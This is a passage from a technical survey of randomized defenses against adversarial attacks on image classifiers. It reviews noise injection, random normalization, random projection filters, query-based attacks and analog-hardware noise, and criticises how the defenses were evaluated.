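Some of the designers' own tests suggest that PGD was failing. At ε = 8/255, accuracy was 71.2% under PGD with 100 random restarts but only 49.0% under the Square attack, which uses no gradients. This gap is a warning sign of gradient masking. Eustratiadis and colleagues reported that their defense did not show this sign, but they checked by comparing PGD with attacks that alter one to five pixels, not with the Square attack.

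Accuracy under PGD also hardly depended on the size of the perturbation. It fell from 93.2% to 73.2% at ε = 1/255, but only to 69.7% at 16/255. A robust network's accuracy should decline more steadily. This pattern suggests that PGD either succeeded almost at once or had no useful gradient to follow.

In another experiment, the designers trained a network without noise, froze its weights, and then trained the noise. The resulting network had 41.6% accuracy under PGD and 93.1% on clean images. Because the noise barely changes clean accuracy, an attacker could turn it off, find a change that fools the undefended network by a wide margin, and expect that change to fool the noisy network too. The 41.6% is therefore probably an artifact of the attack.

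They also checked whether random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss. They chose 100 images on which the one-step attack had already succeeded, and random changes fooled the network on only two. A valid test would have used images on which the gradient attack had failed.

An attacker can easily average out the noise because it is in the last layer. That layer is linear, so its scores averaged over noise draws are exactly the scores of the noise-free network. An attacker can also compute the features once, sample thousands of noise draws at the last layer, average the gradients there, and backpropagate the average through the rest of the network in a single pass. EOT then takes little more computation than ordinary PGD, and the averaged gradient has almost no randomness left. If PGD still fails, the cause is something other than randomness, perhaps class scores so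 far apart that the gradient vanishes, as Feng and colleagues found in Bayesian networks.

### What the loss-smoothing attack did to them

Two years later, much the same team attacked its own design along with the others. It used the attack that Eustratiadis and colleagues had used against parametric noise injection, with gradients averaged over noisy copies of the image as well as over noise draws. The copies can help the attacker find a direction that increases the loss where the loss at a single point is jagged or flat. These copies may lie outside the perturbation bound because the attacker uses them only to compute the gradient.

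With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, accuracy was:

| Defense | PGD, 10 steps | Smoothed, 10 steps | PGD, 100 steps | Smoothed, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learn2Perturb | 56.1% | 47.2% | 20.5% | 18.2% |
| Simple and effective stochastic network | 39.8% | 21.3% | 13.9% | 12.5% |
| Weight-covariance alignment | 61.7% | 53.3% | 58.6% | 37.6% |

For Learn2Perturb and the simple and effective network, the number of attack steps mattered most. Going from 10 to 100 steps lowered Learn2Perturb's accuracy by 35.6 points, from 56.1% to 20.5%, and smoothing then removed only another 2.3. The 56.1% may not be a new measurement, because it matches the figure Learn2Perturb's designers published for seven steps. But in a separate test with 16 noise draws and 10 steps, the retrained network scored 54.4%, still far above 20.5%.

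Weight-covariance alignment showed the opposite pattern. More attack steps hardly lowered accuracy, while smoothing lowered it by 21 points. That would make sense if the loss is nearly flat around many images. More steps don't help when there is no slope to follow, but there may be one at the copies some distance away that smoothing uses. A momentum-based attack with smoothing lowered the defense's accuracy to 34.8%.

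Deterministic defenses can also produce this kind of roughness. One example is k-winners-take-all, which replaces the usual activation function with a discontinuous one. The same attack reduced its accuracy from 58.0% to 33.1% in ten steps.

The attack paper has no adversarially trained baseline without noise. In other work, a ResNet-18 with adversarial training alone kept 47.7% accuracy under AutoAttack at the same bound, so all three defenses look weaker. The comparison is most reliable for the two that train on clean images. Learn2Perturb includes adversarial training, and a score of 18.2% would mean that the noise had undone most of the benefit of that training. The retrained version of parametric noise injection gave similarly low figures, so the retraining may have gone wrong.

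In 2022, other researchers were still taking the designers' results at face value. *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks* (2022) says that stochastic networks remain more robust even under stronger attacks, and cites only the papers that introduced parametric noise injection and these three defenses. *Rethinking Feature Uncertainty in Stochastic Neural Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) proposes training the feature noise to have as much variance as possible, on the theory that more uncertainty makes a network more robust, but an attacker can still average over noise with higher variance.

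### Random normalization

A normalization layer shifts and rescales activations to a standard range:

γ · (h − μ)/σ + β

with γ and β learned. Batch normalization uses values of μ and σ stored during training, whereas instance normalization computes them afresh for each channel of each image. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Random Normalization Aggregation for Adversarial Defense*, put both in every normalization layer and chose between them at random on each run. A ResNet-18 has 20 such layers, which gives 2²⁰, or about a million, paths through the network. All the paths share the same convolutional weights.

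The random network is based on the observation that adversarial examples transfer poorly between networks with different normalization. Adversarially trained networks classified about 50% of adversarial examples correctly under direct attack, but about 70% when the examples were computed on a network with another type of normalization. The random network is meant to turn every white-box attack into such a transfer attack.

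Training follows the same idea. Each step draws a path a, runs ten steps of PGD on it, draws a second path b, and updates the weights to classify the altered images on b:

min over W of E[ L(f(x′ₐ; b), y) ]

where x′ₐ is the adversarial example for path a. The network reached 84.3% clean accuracy and 60.7% under 20 steps of PGD, compared with 81.8% and 52.2% for plain adversarial training. The designers credit the higher clean accuracy to training examples that are weaker on path b than on path a. Weaker training examples would also be expected to teach the network less robustness.

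Dong and colleagues also measured how well attacks transfer between paths. When the attacked and tested paths differed in ten layers, as two random paths typically do, accuracy averaged 61.1%. They report almost the same accuracy for the defense, 60.7%, which is therefore about what a transfer attack from one path to another would give. The choice of normalization types matters because it affects this transfer. Combining two similar types, group and layer normalization, gave only 46.7%.

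An attacker can use EOT to look for a change that fools most paths rather than just one. The shared weights should make this easier than fooling separately trained networks. The main paper mentions EOT but gives no results for it.

### Random projection filters

A convolutional filter is a small grid of weights that a network slides across an image. *Adversarial Robustness via Random Projection Filters* (Dong and Xu, 2023) replaces 48 of the 64 filters in the first layer of a ResNet-18 with Gaussian random numbers, redrawn on every run. The other 16 filters and all later layers train as usual. As with random normalization, each training step computes adversarial examples with one set of random filters and trains on them with another.

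The designers justify this with the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which says that random projections into enough dimensions approximately preserve the distances between points. Preserving distances isn't enough for the next layer to use the result, because its weights are fixed while the meaning of each channel changes on every run. Yet a network whose first layer had only random filters reached 73.6% clean accuracy.

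The statistics of the filters help explain this. A random filter's outputs at different positions in the image are jointly Gaussian, with covariances proportional to the inner products between the image patches at those positions. Those inner products don't change from run to run, so later layers can learn to use them. For the same reason, the averaged prediction is a fixed function of the image, which an attacker can estimate by sampling.

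With 48 random filters, the network had 83.8% clean accuracy and 61.3% under 20 steps of PGD. Dong and Xu list five runs with PGD accuracies between 60.8% and 62.1%, so the gain of about nine points over plain adversarial training isn't due to chance. Much of the gain doesn't depend on this design, though, since adding standard Gaussian noise to the inputs of the convolutional layers gave 57.6%, and multiplying the feature maps by Gaussian noise with mean 1 gave 59.5%.

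The position of the random filters mattered more. Under AutoAttack, accuracy was 63.6% with random filters in the second layer, 53.4% in the sixth and 48.1% in the fourteenth, barely above the plain network's 47.7%. Dong and Xu attribute this to deeper layers having more filters and therefore, by their theorem, needing more random ones. Alternatively, early randomness may disturb the attacker's gradient more because it passes through every later layer. Their paper and its supplement contain no EOT test, so their results can't separate the two explanations.

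### Constrained random weights

Ma, Dong and Xu (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness through Random Weight Sampling*, returned to learned noise. They multiply each entry of one layer's input by a random weight μ + σz, and learn both μ and σ during adversarial training. To keep the noise from fading, they require

Σσᵢ ≥ (Σμᵢ − c) / (t · Σ|wᵢ|)

where the wᵢ are one draw of the random weights, c is a small constant, and t is a positive number that the designer chooses. If the total noise falls below this limit after an update, training raises it again. A smaller t demands more noise. An upper limit protects clean accuracy.

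The lower limit comes from an argument about gradients. The derivative of such a layer with respect to its input is the random weight itself, so two runs with very different weights give the attacker very different gradients. The theorem guarantees this dissimilarity only with probability Φ(−t), which is always below one half and is 16% at t = 1. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that this guarantee seems weak and rely on experiments to support it.

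In their tests, the constraint raised the network's score under 20 steps of PGD from 54.6% to 69.5%. The score without it was barely above the 52.2% from plain adversarial training, presumably because training had shrunk the noise again. Fixing the noise strength by hand gave 67.8%, so learning it added less than two points.

Dissimilar gradients are a poor measure of robustness when the attacker can average over many runs. Suppose every μ is 0.1 and every σ is 1. The random weights from two runs are then almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of about 0.01, but the average of 100 draws has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the true mean. Later layers complicate this calculation, but they don't remove the shared direction, which is the weakness *DRIFT* describes.

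### Why AutoAttack did worse than PGD

Dong and Xu coauthored all three papers on sampled components and weights, and the papers share a baseline, which makes their results easy to compare. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, accuracy was:

| Network | Clean | One-step attack | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 81.8% | 56.7% | 52.2% | 47.7% |
| Additive noise | 81.2% | 59.2% | 57.6% | 62.3% |
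| Multiplicative noise | 83.2% | 61.9% | 59.5% | 63.8% |
| Random normalization | 84.3% | 63.1% | 60.7% | 65.6% |
| Random projection filters | 83.8% | 62.7% | 61.3% | 64.4% |
| Constrained random weights | 83.7% | 66.5% | 69.5% | 73.6% |

AutoAttack contains improved versions of PGD, so it should be the strongest attack here. It is the strongest against the plain network, but it is weaker than PGD against every randomized network. This is probably because standard AutoAttack stops attacking an image as soon as the network misclassifies it once, although the network may classify it correctly on the next run. The papers on random normalization and random filters don't mention using AutoAttack's version for randomized defenses.

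The designers nevertheless present the AutoAttack figures as their strongest evidence. Robust accuracy can't exceed the lowest figure in a table row, so the gain from random filters is at most 13.6 points over the plain network's AutoAttack score, not the 16.7 implied by the last column.

The Carlini–Wagner attack was even less effective, leaving random normalization at 84.5% accuracy, slightly above its accuracy on unaltered images. As with defensive dropout, the attack's minimal changes probably failed on the next random draw.

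The one-step attack beat 20 steps of PGD against constrained random weights, which is another warning sign. The same happened with a wide ResNet and on CIFAR-100. Ma and colleagues' attack procedure could explain this. It draws one set of random weights, keeps it for every step, and tests the resulting image on a new set. Each further step then fits the change to the image more closely to weights that the network will not use again. Even drawing new weights at each step, as naive PGD does, would average out some of the noise.

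### Random filters since 2023

*Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) turns random filters into a deterministic defense. It draws several sets of random filters before training, trains one network with each set, and takes a majority vote of the networks. Because nothing changes between runs, an attacker can compute the exact gradient of every network and attack them all together, so a test of this version wouldn't need EOT.

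*Effective and Robust Multimodal Medical Image Analysis* (2026) also uses random filters, placing them in some convolutional layers of a medical imaging network to make white-box attacks harder. It replaces only a fraction of the filters in those layers because too many random filters make training difficult. The paper describes the random filters as fixed. If that means they stay the same on every run, white-box attackers know them just as they know the other weights.

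## Attackers without exact gradients

Expectation over transformation (EOT) needs a gradient from every noise draw, and some attackers can't compute one. Someone who attacks a classifier through a web service sees only its outputs. Someone who attacks a network on an analog chip may know the intended weights, but not the slightly different ones the chip uses on each run. Both can still average out the noise, but each average takes them more work than it takes a white-box attacker.

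### Estimating a direction from queries

In a score-based attack, each query returns the network's class scores. The attacker tracks the margin m(x), the correct class's score minus the highest other score, and tries to make it negative.

Some attacks estimate the gradient of the margin by finite differences. The attacker picks a random Gaussian direction u, takes a small step of size a along it, and computes

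[ m(x + a·u) − m(x) ] / a · u

For an image with 3,072 pixel values, one direction gives a poor estimate of the gradient, but the average of the estimates over many directions approaches it. NES is an early attack that estimates the gradient this way. Other attacks use random search, such as the Square attack, which changes a randomly placed square of pixels and keeps the change only if the margin falls.

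Either way, the attacker relies on the difference d between two scores, which is small when the step is small. Suppose the defense adds noise with standard deviation σ to every score. An attacker who queries each of the two images k times and averages the answers gets a difference with mean d and standard deviation σ√(2/k). It has the right sign with probability

Φ( (d/σ) · √(k/2) )

To shrink the noise to the size of d, the attacker must query each image k = 2(σ/d)² times, so halving d quadruples the number of queries. With d = 0.01 and σ = 0.1, a single query per image gives the right sign 53% of the time. Raising this to 84% takes 200 queries per image, and raising it to 98% takes 800. At 800 queries per image, a budget of 10,000 queries is enough for six comparisons of two images each.

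A white-box attacker avoids this problem because backpropagation doesn't subtract two nearly equal numbers. *Thwarting finite difference adversarial attacks with output randomization* (2019) adds noise directly to a network's output. Noise with a variance below 10⁻⁶ blocked query attacks, even when they averaged up to 100 samples. With σ = 0.001, averaging 100 repeats still leaves noise of 0.00014 in each difference, which can hide a very small d. But a white-box attacker overcame the same defense by averaging a few samples.

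### Larger steps and fresh directions

The attacker can also make d larger by taking larger steps. Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, analyzed a defense that adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation ν to the image at every query. If the network is roughly linear over such small distances, it multiplies the noise and the attacker's step by the same slope, so σ/d is about ν/a, where a is the step size. With ν = 0.02, the attacker needs about 800 repeats for steps of 0.001 but only two for steps of 0.02.

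Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, reported that small input noise neutralized most of eight query attacks. Qin and colleagues object that such tests overlook attackers who enlarge their steps. In their own test on CIFAR-10, NES almost never failed when its step size and the noise level were both 0.01. But very large steps make the gradient estimate worse. On ImageNet, raising the step size from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the failure rates of NES and another gradient-estimating attack from about 5% to 23% and 26%.

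Repeating a query is also an inefficient way to estimate a gradient. In units of the variance of one noise-free estimate, k repeats along one direction give a variance of 1 + 2(ν/a)²/k, while k different directions give (1 + 2(ν/a)²)/k. With ν = a and k = 10, that is 1.2 compared with 0.3. New directions average out the noise and also cover more of the image. A random search can't pool its comparisons like this because it keeps or rejects a change after each one, and a wrong decision can undo earlier progress.

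Qin and colleagues prove an upper bound on the number of queries an attack may need, which grows roughly as (ν/a)². Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) point out in *Dashed Line Defense* that a defender needs a lower bound, since an upper bound doesn't rule out a much faster attack. Qin and colleagues also conclude that repeating queries has limited value, because one term of a similar bound does not shrink as k grows. That term probably reflects a loose bound, since with enough repeats the attacker sees exact differences in the averaged scores.

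### Results with noise on the image

Qin and colleagues tested several defenses on CIFAR-10 with a wide ResNet, at ε = 0.05 and with at most 10,000 queries per image. They chose the step size and the number of repeats (one, five or ten) that worked best for each attack. The number in brackets is the average number of queries in successful attacks:

| Defense | Clean accuracy | NES success | Square success |
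|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.6% | 99.0% (466) | 98.0% (137) |
| Image noise, ν = 0.02 | 93.6% | 95.0% (843) | 88.4% (762) |
| Image noise, ν = 0.05, network fine-tuned on noisy images | 92.4% | 48.4% (2,806) | 62.2% (1,207) |
| Random self-ensemble | 84.1% | 60.4% (1,246) | 75.7% (413) |
| Parametric noise injection | 87.2% | 27.5% (1,071) | 38.8% (295) |
| Adversarial training | 89.5% | 19.3% (822) | 50.1% (1,135) |
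| Adversarial training and image noise, ν = 0.05 | 87.4% | 15.8% (2,499) | 27.0% (1,171) |

Adding mild noise to an ordinary network slowed the Square attack more than fivefold, but the attack still succeeded on 88% of images. Noise protected the adversarially trained network more, cutting the attack's success rate by 23 percentage points and clean accuracy by two. An adversarially trained network tolerates stronger noise, and its margin probably changes less with each step, so d is smaller. These tests count an attack as successful once the returned margin is negative, so some successes may be due to chance draws of the noise.

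In a separate test with a fixed budget of 10,000 queries and ν = 0.02, repeating each query ten times raised the Square attack's success rate from 69.9% to 87.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 64.7% to 82.9% on ImageNet. For NES on ImageNet, repeats lowered the success rate slightly, from 23.8% to 21.9%, as the variance calculation predicts. On CIFAR-10, repeats raised NES's success rate from 51.6% to 55.7%, which the calculation doesn't explain.

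Fu and colleagues retested the same defense in 2026 on ImageNet images that the undefended network classified correctly. With 2,500 queries at ε = 0.05, the Square attack reduced a wide ResNet's accuracy to 1.6% without noise and 53.3% with noise at ν = 0.02. The noise alone caused errors on 4.2% of the images. They also tried attacks that reverse direction or sometimes accept a worse image, but these changes made little difference against noise. They did not try repeating queries, which strengthened the Square attack in the earlier tests, so 53.3% probably overstates the network's accuracy against an attacker who repeats queries.

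### Results with noise on hidden features

Nguyen, Lao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks*, moved the noise to hidden layers of an already trained network. Their analysis treats the network as locally linear and asks how often the noise makes a random search choose wrongly. If r is the standard deviation of the noise in a comparison divided by that of the true differences, the probability works out to

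arctan(r) / π

It is 25% when r = 1 and 47% when r = 10, and cannot exceed 50%, so adding more noise has diminishing returns. For a given amount of noise at a layer, r is larger where the margin is more sensitive to that layer's activations. This sensitivity can also lower clean accuracy, so Nguyen and colleagues compared defenses at matched clean accuracy.

On CIFAR-10, the Square attack reduced an undefended VGG19 from 96.3% accuracy to 0.1%. Noise on either the image or the hidden features lowered clean accuracy to 94.9%. With 10,000 queries per image, accuracy under attack was:

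| Attack | Repeats per query | Image noise | Feature noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 1 | 27.1% | 58.4% |
| Square | 10 | 3.2% | 23.1% |
| SignHunter, a search over signs | 1 | 21.8% | 42.4% |
| SignHunter, a search over signs | 10 | 7.6% | 17.0% |
| NES | 1 | 58.0% | 77.9% |
| NES | 10 | 78.8% | 86.0% |

Repeating queries greatly strengthened both search attacks but weakened NES, which would have been more effective if the extra queries had tested new directions. Feature noise protected better than image noise throughout, but ten repeats removed more than half of its apparent robustness to the Square attack. Nobody has tested whether 100 repeats and a larger query budget would remove the rest.

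The benefit also depends on the network. On ImageNet, without repeats, feature noise left VGG19 with 21.6% accuracy under the Square attack and DeiT, a vision transformer, with 69.1%. The noise lowered clean accuracy by 1.6 points for VGG19 and 1.2 points for DeiT.

Designers continue to propose randomized defenses against score-based attacks, including *Random Logit Scaling* (2026).

### Attacks that see only labels

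Some services return only the predicted class. A label-only attack starts from an image that the network already misclassifies and moves it toward the original while staying just past the decision boundary. It finds the boundary by binary search, so one wrong answer can make the search end in the wrong place.

Noise looks very effective against older attacks of this kind. Nguyen and colleagues found that under the SignFlip attack, a ResNet-50's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 20.5% with no defense, 85.5% with image noise and 82.5% with feature noise.

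*PopSkipJump* (Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause, 2021) presents a label-only attack for noisy classifiers. It replaces the binary search of the older HopSkipJump attack with a statistical one, which estimates the position of the boundary and the local noise level, and then makes only as many queries as that noise requires. In a test on MNIST, 5% of the classifier's answers were replaced with random wrong labels. HopSkipJump then needed a change almost four times as large to fool the classifier, while PopSkipJump needed no larger a change than without noise. PopSkipJump used about 35% more queries than HopSkipJump.

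The attack needs only slightly more queries because random wrong answers shrink the average answer without changing its direction. If a share e of the answers is wrong on each side of the boundary, the average is multiplied by 1 − 2e. Estimating the boundary's direction then takes 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many queries, or 23% more at e = 5%. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also tested several published randomized defenses and found that they added almost no robustness to label-only attacks.

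### Attackers who keep trying

Lucas and colleagues see an advantage for attackers who can resubmit an image, and this advantage is large even when each try rarely works. If an altered image fools a noisy network on 5% of tries, the chance of at least one success in N tries is 1 − 0.95^N, or 40% after 10 tries, 92% after 50 and 99.4% after 100. An evaluator who scores each image on a single run would report 95% robust accuracy.

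A network that always misclassifies 5% of the altered images and never misclassifies the rest would have the same 95% accuracy, but an attacker would gain nothing by resubmitting an image. The average success rate therefore doesn't show how much resubmitting helps, and an evaluator needs the rate for each image.

Averaging predictions reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If single runs choose between two classes and are right 70% of the time, a majority vote over 100 runs is wrong about twice in 100,000 tries. Votes are less reliable on images where single runs split almost evenly between the classes. Lucas and colleagues classified 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image and took votes over groups of copies, as randomized smoothing does. Even with 100 copies per vote, the share of images that the classifier got right every time fell as the number of tries grew.

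Reusing one noise draw for every query prevents this decline, but it also gives query attackers exact differences between outputs again. Lucas and colleagues do not measure this effect. A defender could instead compute the draw from the image with a secret key, so that an identical image always gets the same answer and a slightly different one gets new noise. But an attacker could then get a fresh draw by changing one pixel by one level.

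Fu and colleagues' own defense alters the reported scores by a fixed rule, not at random. The rule has many small jumps, so a lower reported margin often doesn't mean a lower true one. The predicted label never changes, so the defense doesn't reduce clean accuracy, but it also doesn't protect against label-only attacks. On the wide ResNet, it kept 60.9% accuracy under the best of their attacks, compared with 53.1% for image noise. They also considered a random version but describe it as easier to bypass.

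### Noise from analog hardware

Analog in-memory chips produce noise whether or not anyone wants a defense. An ordinary processor spends much of its time and energy moving weights between memory and the arithmetic units. An analog chip stores each weight as the electrical conductance of tiny devices and computes where the weights are. If voltage Vᵢ represents input i, and G⁺ᵢⱼ and G⁻ᵢⱼ are the conductances for the positive and negative parts of a weight, the output current is

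Iⱼ = Σ Vᵢ · (G⁺ᵢⱼ − G⁻ᵢⱼ)

Each device multiplies by Ohm's law, and the currents add up where the wires meet.

The chip can't set a conductance exactly, so each weight starts with a programming error that stays until someone reprograms it. Read noise makes the conductance fluctuate from run to run, and the circuits that measure the current add output noise. A layer therefore computes

(W + P + R)h + e

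where P is the programming error, R is read noise and e is output noise. R and e are part of the noise draw z. P is the same on every run, so it only turns the network into a slightly different one. Conductances also drift over time.

Lammie, Büchel and colleagues (2024), in *The Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Analog In-Memory Computing*, ran attacks on a real chip of this kind, IBM's HERMES Project Chip. It stores about 4.2 million weights in phase-change memory, across 64 cores that each hold a 256-by-256 grid. They trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 with noise added to its weights to prepare it for the hardware. Its accuracy was 87.8% in ordinary arithmetic and 84.3% on the chip.

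The experiments measured how often PGD, the Square attack and an attack that alters only a few pixels changed a correct answer. The network resisted all three better on the chip than in ordinary arithmetic or on a simulated 4-bit digital accelerator. Simulations of the chip gave the same result for a larger image classifier and for RoBERTa, a language model with 125 million parameters, on a task about whether one sentence follows from another.

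Lammie and colleagues note that gradient masking cannot affect the Square and few-pixel attacks, which use no gradients, but noise disrupts those attacks too. They don't describe any attack that repeats queries or averages gradients over noise draws.

Another doubt comes from their simulations of separate noise sources, in which they set each type of noise to lower clean accuracy by the same five points. Output noise protected the network more than weight noise did, and it made no difference whether the noise changed on every run or stayed fixed. A network with fixed noise is deterministic, so unpredictability can't explain its robustness if the attacker had the same fixed noise. If the attacker had a different sample, the test was a transfer attack. The paper doesn't make clear which noise the attacker had.

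### Attacking the chip itself

Lammie and colleagues also gave the attacker full access to the chip. In this hardware-in-the-loop attack, the attacker works as follows:

1. Send 2,000 random input vectors through each grid of weights and fit the weights that best explain the outputs.
2. Run the image through the chip and record the input to every layer and the final scores.
3. Compute the gradient in ordinary arithmetic from the fitted weights and recorded values.
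4. Change the image and repeat from step 2.

This resembles backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), with the fitted weights as the substitute. On 1,000 test images, PGD computed this way worked better against the chip than PGD computed on a software model of it, but it still succeeded less often than the same attack on the digital accelerator.

In earlier work on simulated analog hardware, the attacker's level of access had a larger effect. *On the Intrinsic Robustness of NVM Crossbars Against Adversarial Attacks* (Roy, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2020) tested attackers with and without knowledge of the hardware. According to *On the Noise Stability and Robustness of Adversarially Trained Networks* (2021), the hardware improved robustness by obscuring the gradients, and the gain shrank significantly once the attacker had full access.

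Physical noise does not seem to rule out the usual averaged attack, EOT, which requires that the noise distribution not depend on the image. Lammie and colleagues' model of the chip meets this requirement, since read noise depends on the stored conductance and output noise has a fixed size. The programming error is not much of an obstacle either. Each output depends on 256 weights, so by the usual least-squares formula, fitting them to 2,000 measurements would predict a layer's output to within about 0.4 times the noise of a single run. More measurements would reduce the prediction error further.

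An attacker without the chip can average over many chips simulated in software, treating the programming error as one more random draw. Lammie and colleagues argue that attacks on one chip are of little use against others because each has its own errors. But an attack that averages over chips would target what the chips have in common, and Lammie and colleagues' software model already closely matched the real chip's behavior under attack.

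Running the averaged attack on the real chip would be slow, since each step must wait for the previous one, and drift may force the attacker to fit the weights again. In simulation, drift lowered clean accuracy from 87.1% to 83.7% in a day. Both problems add to the time and equipment the attack needs, and they matter most when the attacker can't get a chip. No one seems to have published a test of an averaged attack on this hardware, so it is unknown how much of the reported robustness would survive.

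Engineers are also trying to remove the noise. *Achieving high precision in analog in-memory computing systems* (Mannocci, Larelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews methods such as error-correcting codes and splitting a weight across several devices. Lammie and colleagues expect the chips' robustness to fall as their precision improves, and suggest that designers could keep or add noise on purpose. The noise would then be a deliberate defense like the others, and designers would have to justify the same loss of accuracy on clean inputs.

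## Test-time noise compared with noise in training

Most of the defenses described so far add noise during both training and testing, so either could explain a higher score. Wang and colleagues tested several of these defenses under one protocol, as did Dziedzic and Krishnan. *GradDiv* (Lee, Kim and Lee, 2021) did the same with a wider range of attacks. In its tests, adding weight noise to adversarial training did not improve the score. Learned random weights still scored 7.5 percentage points above their baseline, but that baseline was weak.

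### What a fair comparison needs

Suppose a plain network has robust accuracy A. A network trained with noise has robust accuracy B with the noise off and C with the noise on. The total gain then splits into two parts:

C − A = (B − A) + (C − B)

The first part comes from training and the second from noise at test time. All three figures are upper limits, and the limit on C is usually the loosest, since noise hinders the attack, so the test-time part tends to look too large. Five controls reduce these errors:

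- **A deterministic baseline tuned as hard as the defense.** Zimmermann's retuning of plain adversarial training gained 3.8 points at one bound, as much as some defenses claim.
- **A noise-off test.** Without B, nobody can split the gain.
- **A transfer attack from the noise-free model.** If it works better than a direct attack, C is too high.
- **More noise draws per step (k) until accuracy stops falling.** The same goes for the number of steps.
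- **Equal clean accuracy.** A network can often gain robustness by giving up clean accuracy, with or without noise.

### Noise added only at test time

Dziedzic and Krishnan added Gaussian noise to the weights of a VGG16 trained without it and ran a Carlini–Wagner attack on CIFAR-10. Noise with σ = 0.01 hardly affected clean accuracy and gave no robustness. At σ = 0.02, accuracy fell to chance. A network trained with the noise tolerated σ = 0.07 and was more robust, but somewhat less accurate on clean images.

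Wang and colleagues kept clean accuracy nearly equal instead. They measured how much the gradient at each pixel varied between runs, and how many targeted PGD attacks each network resisted, averaged over several perturbation bounds:

| Defense | Clean accuracy | Gradient deviation | Attacks resisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.2% | 0 | 29.2% |
| Activation pruning | 79.2% | 0.03 | 29.4% |
| Dropout, rate 0.3 | 78.7% | 0.23 | 29.6% |
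| Dropout, rate 0.7 | 76.0% | 0.52 | 32.6% |
| Gaussian noise | 78.0% | 0.64 | 39.9% |
| Random switching, 10 × 10 channels | 78.9% | 0.74 | 61.0% |
| Random switching, 30 × 30 channels | 78.7% | 0.80 | 69.7% |

The correlation between the last two columns could mean that varied gradients make a defense effective, as they interpret it, or merely that varied gradients weaken the attack. For pruning, dropout and Gaussian noise, the second explanation fits better, because every attack succeeded at ε = 8/255 and adversarial examples computed with the noise off worked about as well as averaged ones. The ten-point gain from Gaussian noise appeared at smaller bounds, and that network also trained with noise and dropout, so training alone could explain the gain.

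The noise strengths recommended by random self-ensemble's designers lowered this small network's clean accuracy to about 60%, so Wang and colleagues used a tenth of the noise to match clean accuracy. Their result is therefore weak evidence of how the defense performs at full strength. A fairer test would have compared the network at full noise with an adversarially trained network of equally low clean accuracy.

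They also score each defense by the extra attacks it resists per point of clean accuracy lost, adding 0.2 points to the accuracy loss to keep the ratio stable. Random switching averaged 35.4 under PGD, compared with 7.4 for adversarial training. The ratio is still unstable when the accuracy loss is small. At ε = 8/255, switching resisted 48.9% of attacks for a loss of at most 0.48 points, which gives a score of 72 if the undefended network resisted none. Shifting clean accuracy by its reported deviation of about 0.23 points would change that score to 54 or 109.

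### Noise compared with adversarial training

Lee and colleagues trained VGG16 networks for CIFAR-10 and attacked them at ε = 8/255 with 50 steps of PGD and several other attacks. Each prediction averaged 20 noise draws. The PGD columns below differ in whether the attack kept one draw throughout, drew once per step, or averaged ten draws per step. The last column is accuracy against all the attacks combined:

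| Network | Clean | One fixed draw | One draw per step | Ten draws per step | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 78.8% | 37.4% | – | – | 35.4% |
| Random self-ensemble | 84.3% | 30.8% | 22.7% | 39.7% | 19.3% |
| Parametric noise injection | 81.2% | 44.1% | 37.6% | 35.6% | 34.8% |
| Adv-BNN | 75.8% | 66.3% | 50.3% | 43.4% | 43.0% |
| Adv-BNN with GradDiv | 77.5% | 75.7% | 59.2% | 45.9% | 45.8% |

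This test attacks parametric noise injection using averaged gradients and many steps, and runs the same attack on a plain adversarially trained network. No other test of the defense does all of this. When the attack uses one fixed draw of noise, the defense appears to gain 6.7 points over the plain network, close to the figure its designers reported. Drawing new noise at each step reduces the gain to 0.2 points, and averaging gradients over ten draws turns it into a loss of 1.8 points. The noisy network is slightly more accurate on clean images and slightly less robust, which is a common trade-off.

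Random self-ensemble, which trains without adversarial examples, has about half the robust accuracy of adversarial training. The 39.7% reported for it under ten draws is probably an error, because the paper's supplement lists 22.4% for ten draws at the nearly identical bound of 0.03. Either way, the earlier figures of 31% to 40% for this defense were too high.

Adv-BNN keeps a lead of 7.5 points over adversarial training, with clean accuracy three points lower. Zimmermann had not been able to test it on CIFAR-10, so this is the best evidence in its favor. However, the baseline is weak. The plain ResNet-18 in Dong and Xu's papers, which is a different architecture, kept 47.7% under AutoAttack. Lee and colleagues found that the lead disappears at larger bounds. With 20 draws per step, Adv-BNN scored 44.5% to adversarial training's 39.5% at ε = 0.03, but 6.3% to its 7.2% at ε = 0.07. Adv-BNN's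 training also includes a penalty that keeps the weights close to a prior, which could improve robustness even with the noise off.

Dziedzic and Krishnan report a more favorable result for noise in hidden layers. They trained ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, and attacked them with up to 1,000 steps of PGD. Random self-ensemble was less robust than adversarial training under PGD but more robust under the Carlini–Wagner attack. Combining random self-ensemble with adversarial training did better than adversarial training alone under both attacks, and better than parametric noise injection in most cases. They think hidden features can tolerate more noise than weights because feature values vary about ten times as much.

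That combination may be the most promising lead in these studies, but it needs a harder test. Averaging ten draws per step lowered the accuracy of random self-ensemble by about ten points compared with standard PGD, and further draws had diminishing returns. The paper does not show how accuracy changed with the number of draws for the combined network. Dziedzic and Krishnan write that they do not believe regularization fully explains the benefit of noise, but they never switch the noise off in a network trained with it.

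No study applied all five controls:

| Control | Wang and colleagues | Dziedzic and Krishnan | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally tuned baseline | No, trained at smaller bounds than the test | Standard settings | Standard settings |
| Noise-off test | No | No | No |
| Transfer from the noise-free model | Yes | Only from a separately trained network | No |
| More draws until accuracy settles | Yes, in a pilot test | Yes, for random self-ensemble | Up to 20 on CIFAR-10 |
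| Equal clean accuracy | Within about three points | No | No |

### Measuring how far gradients agree

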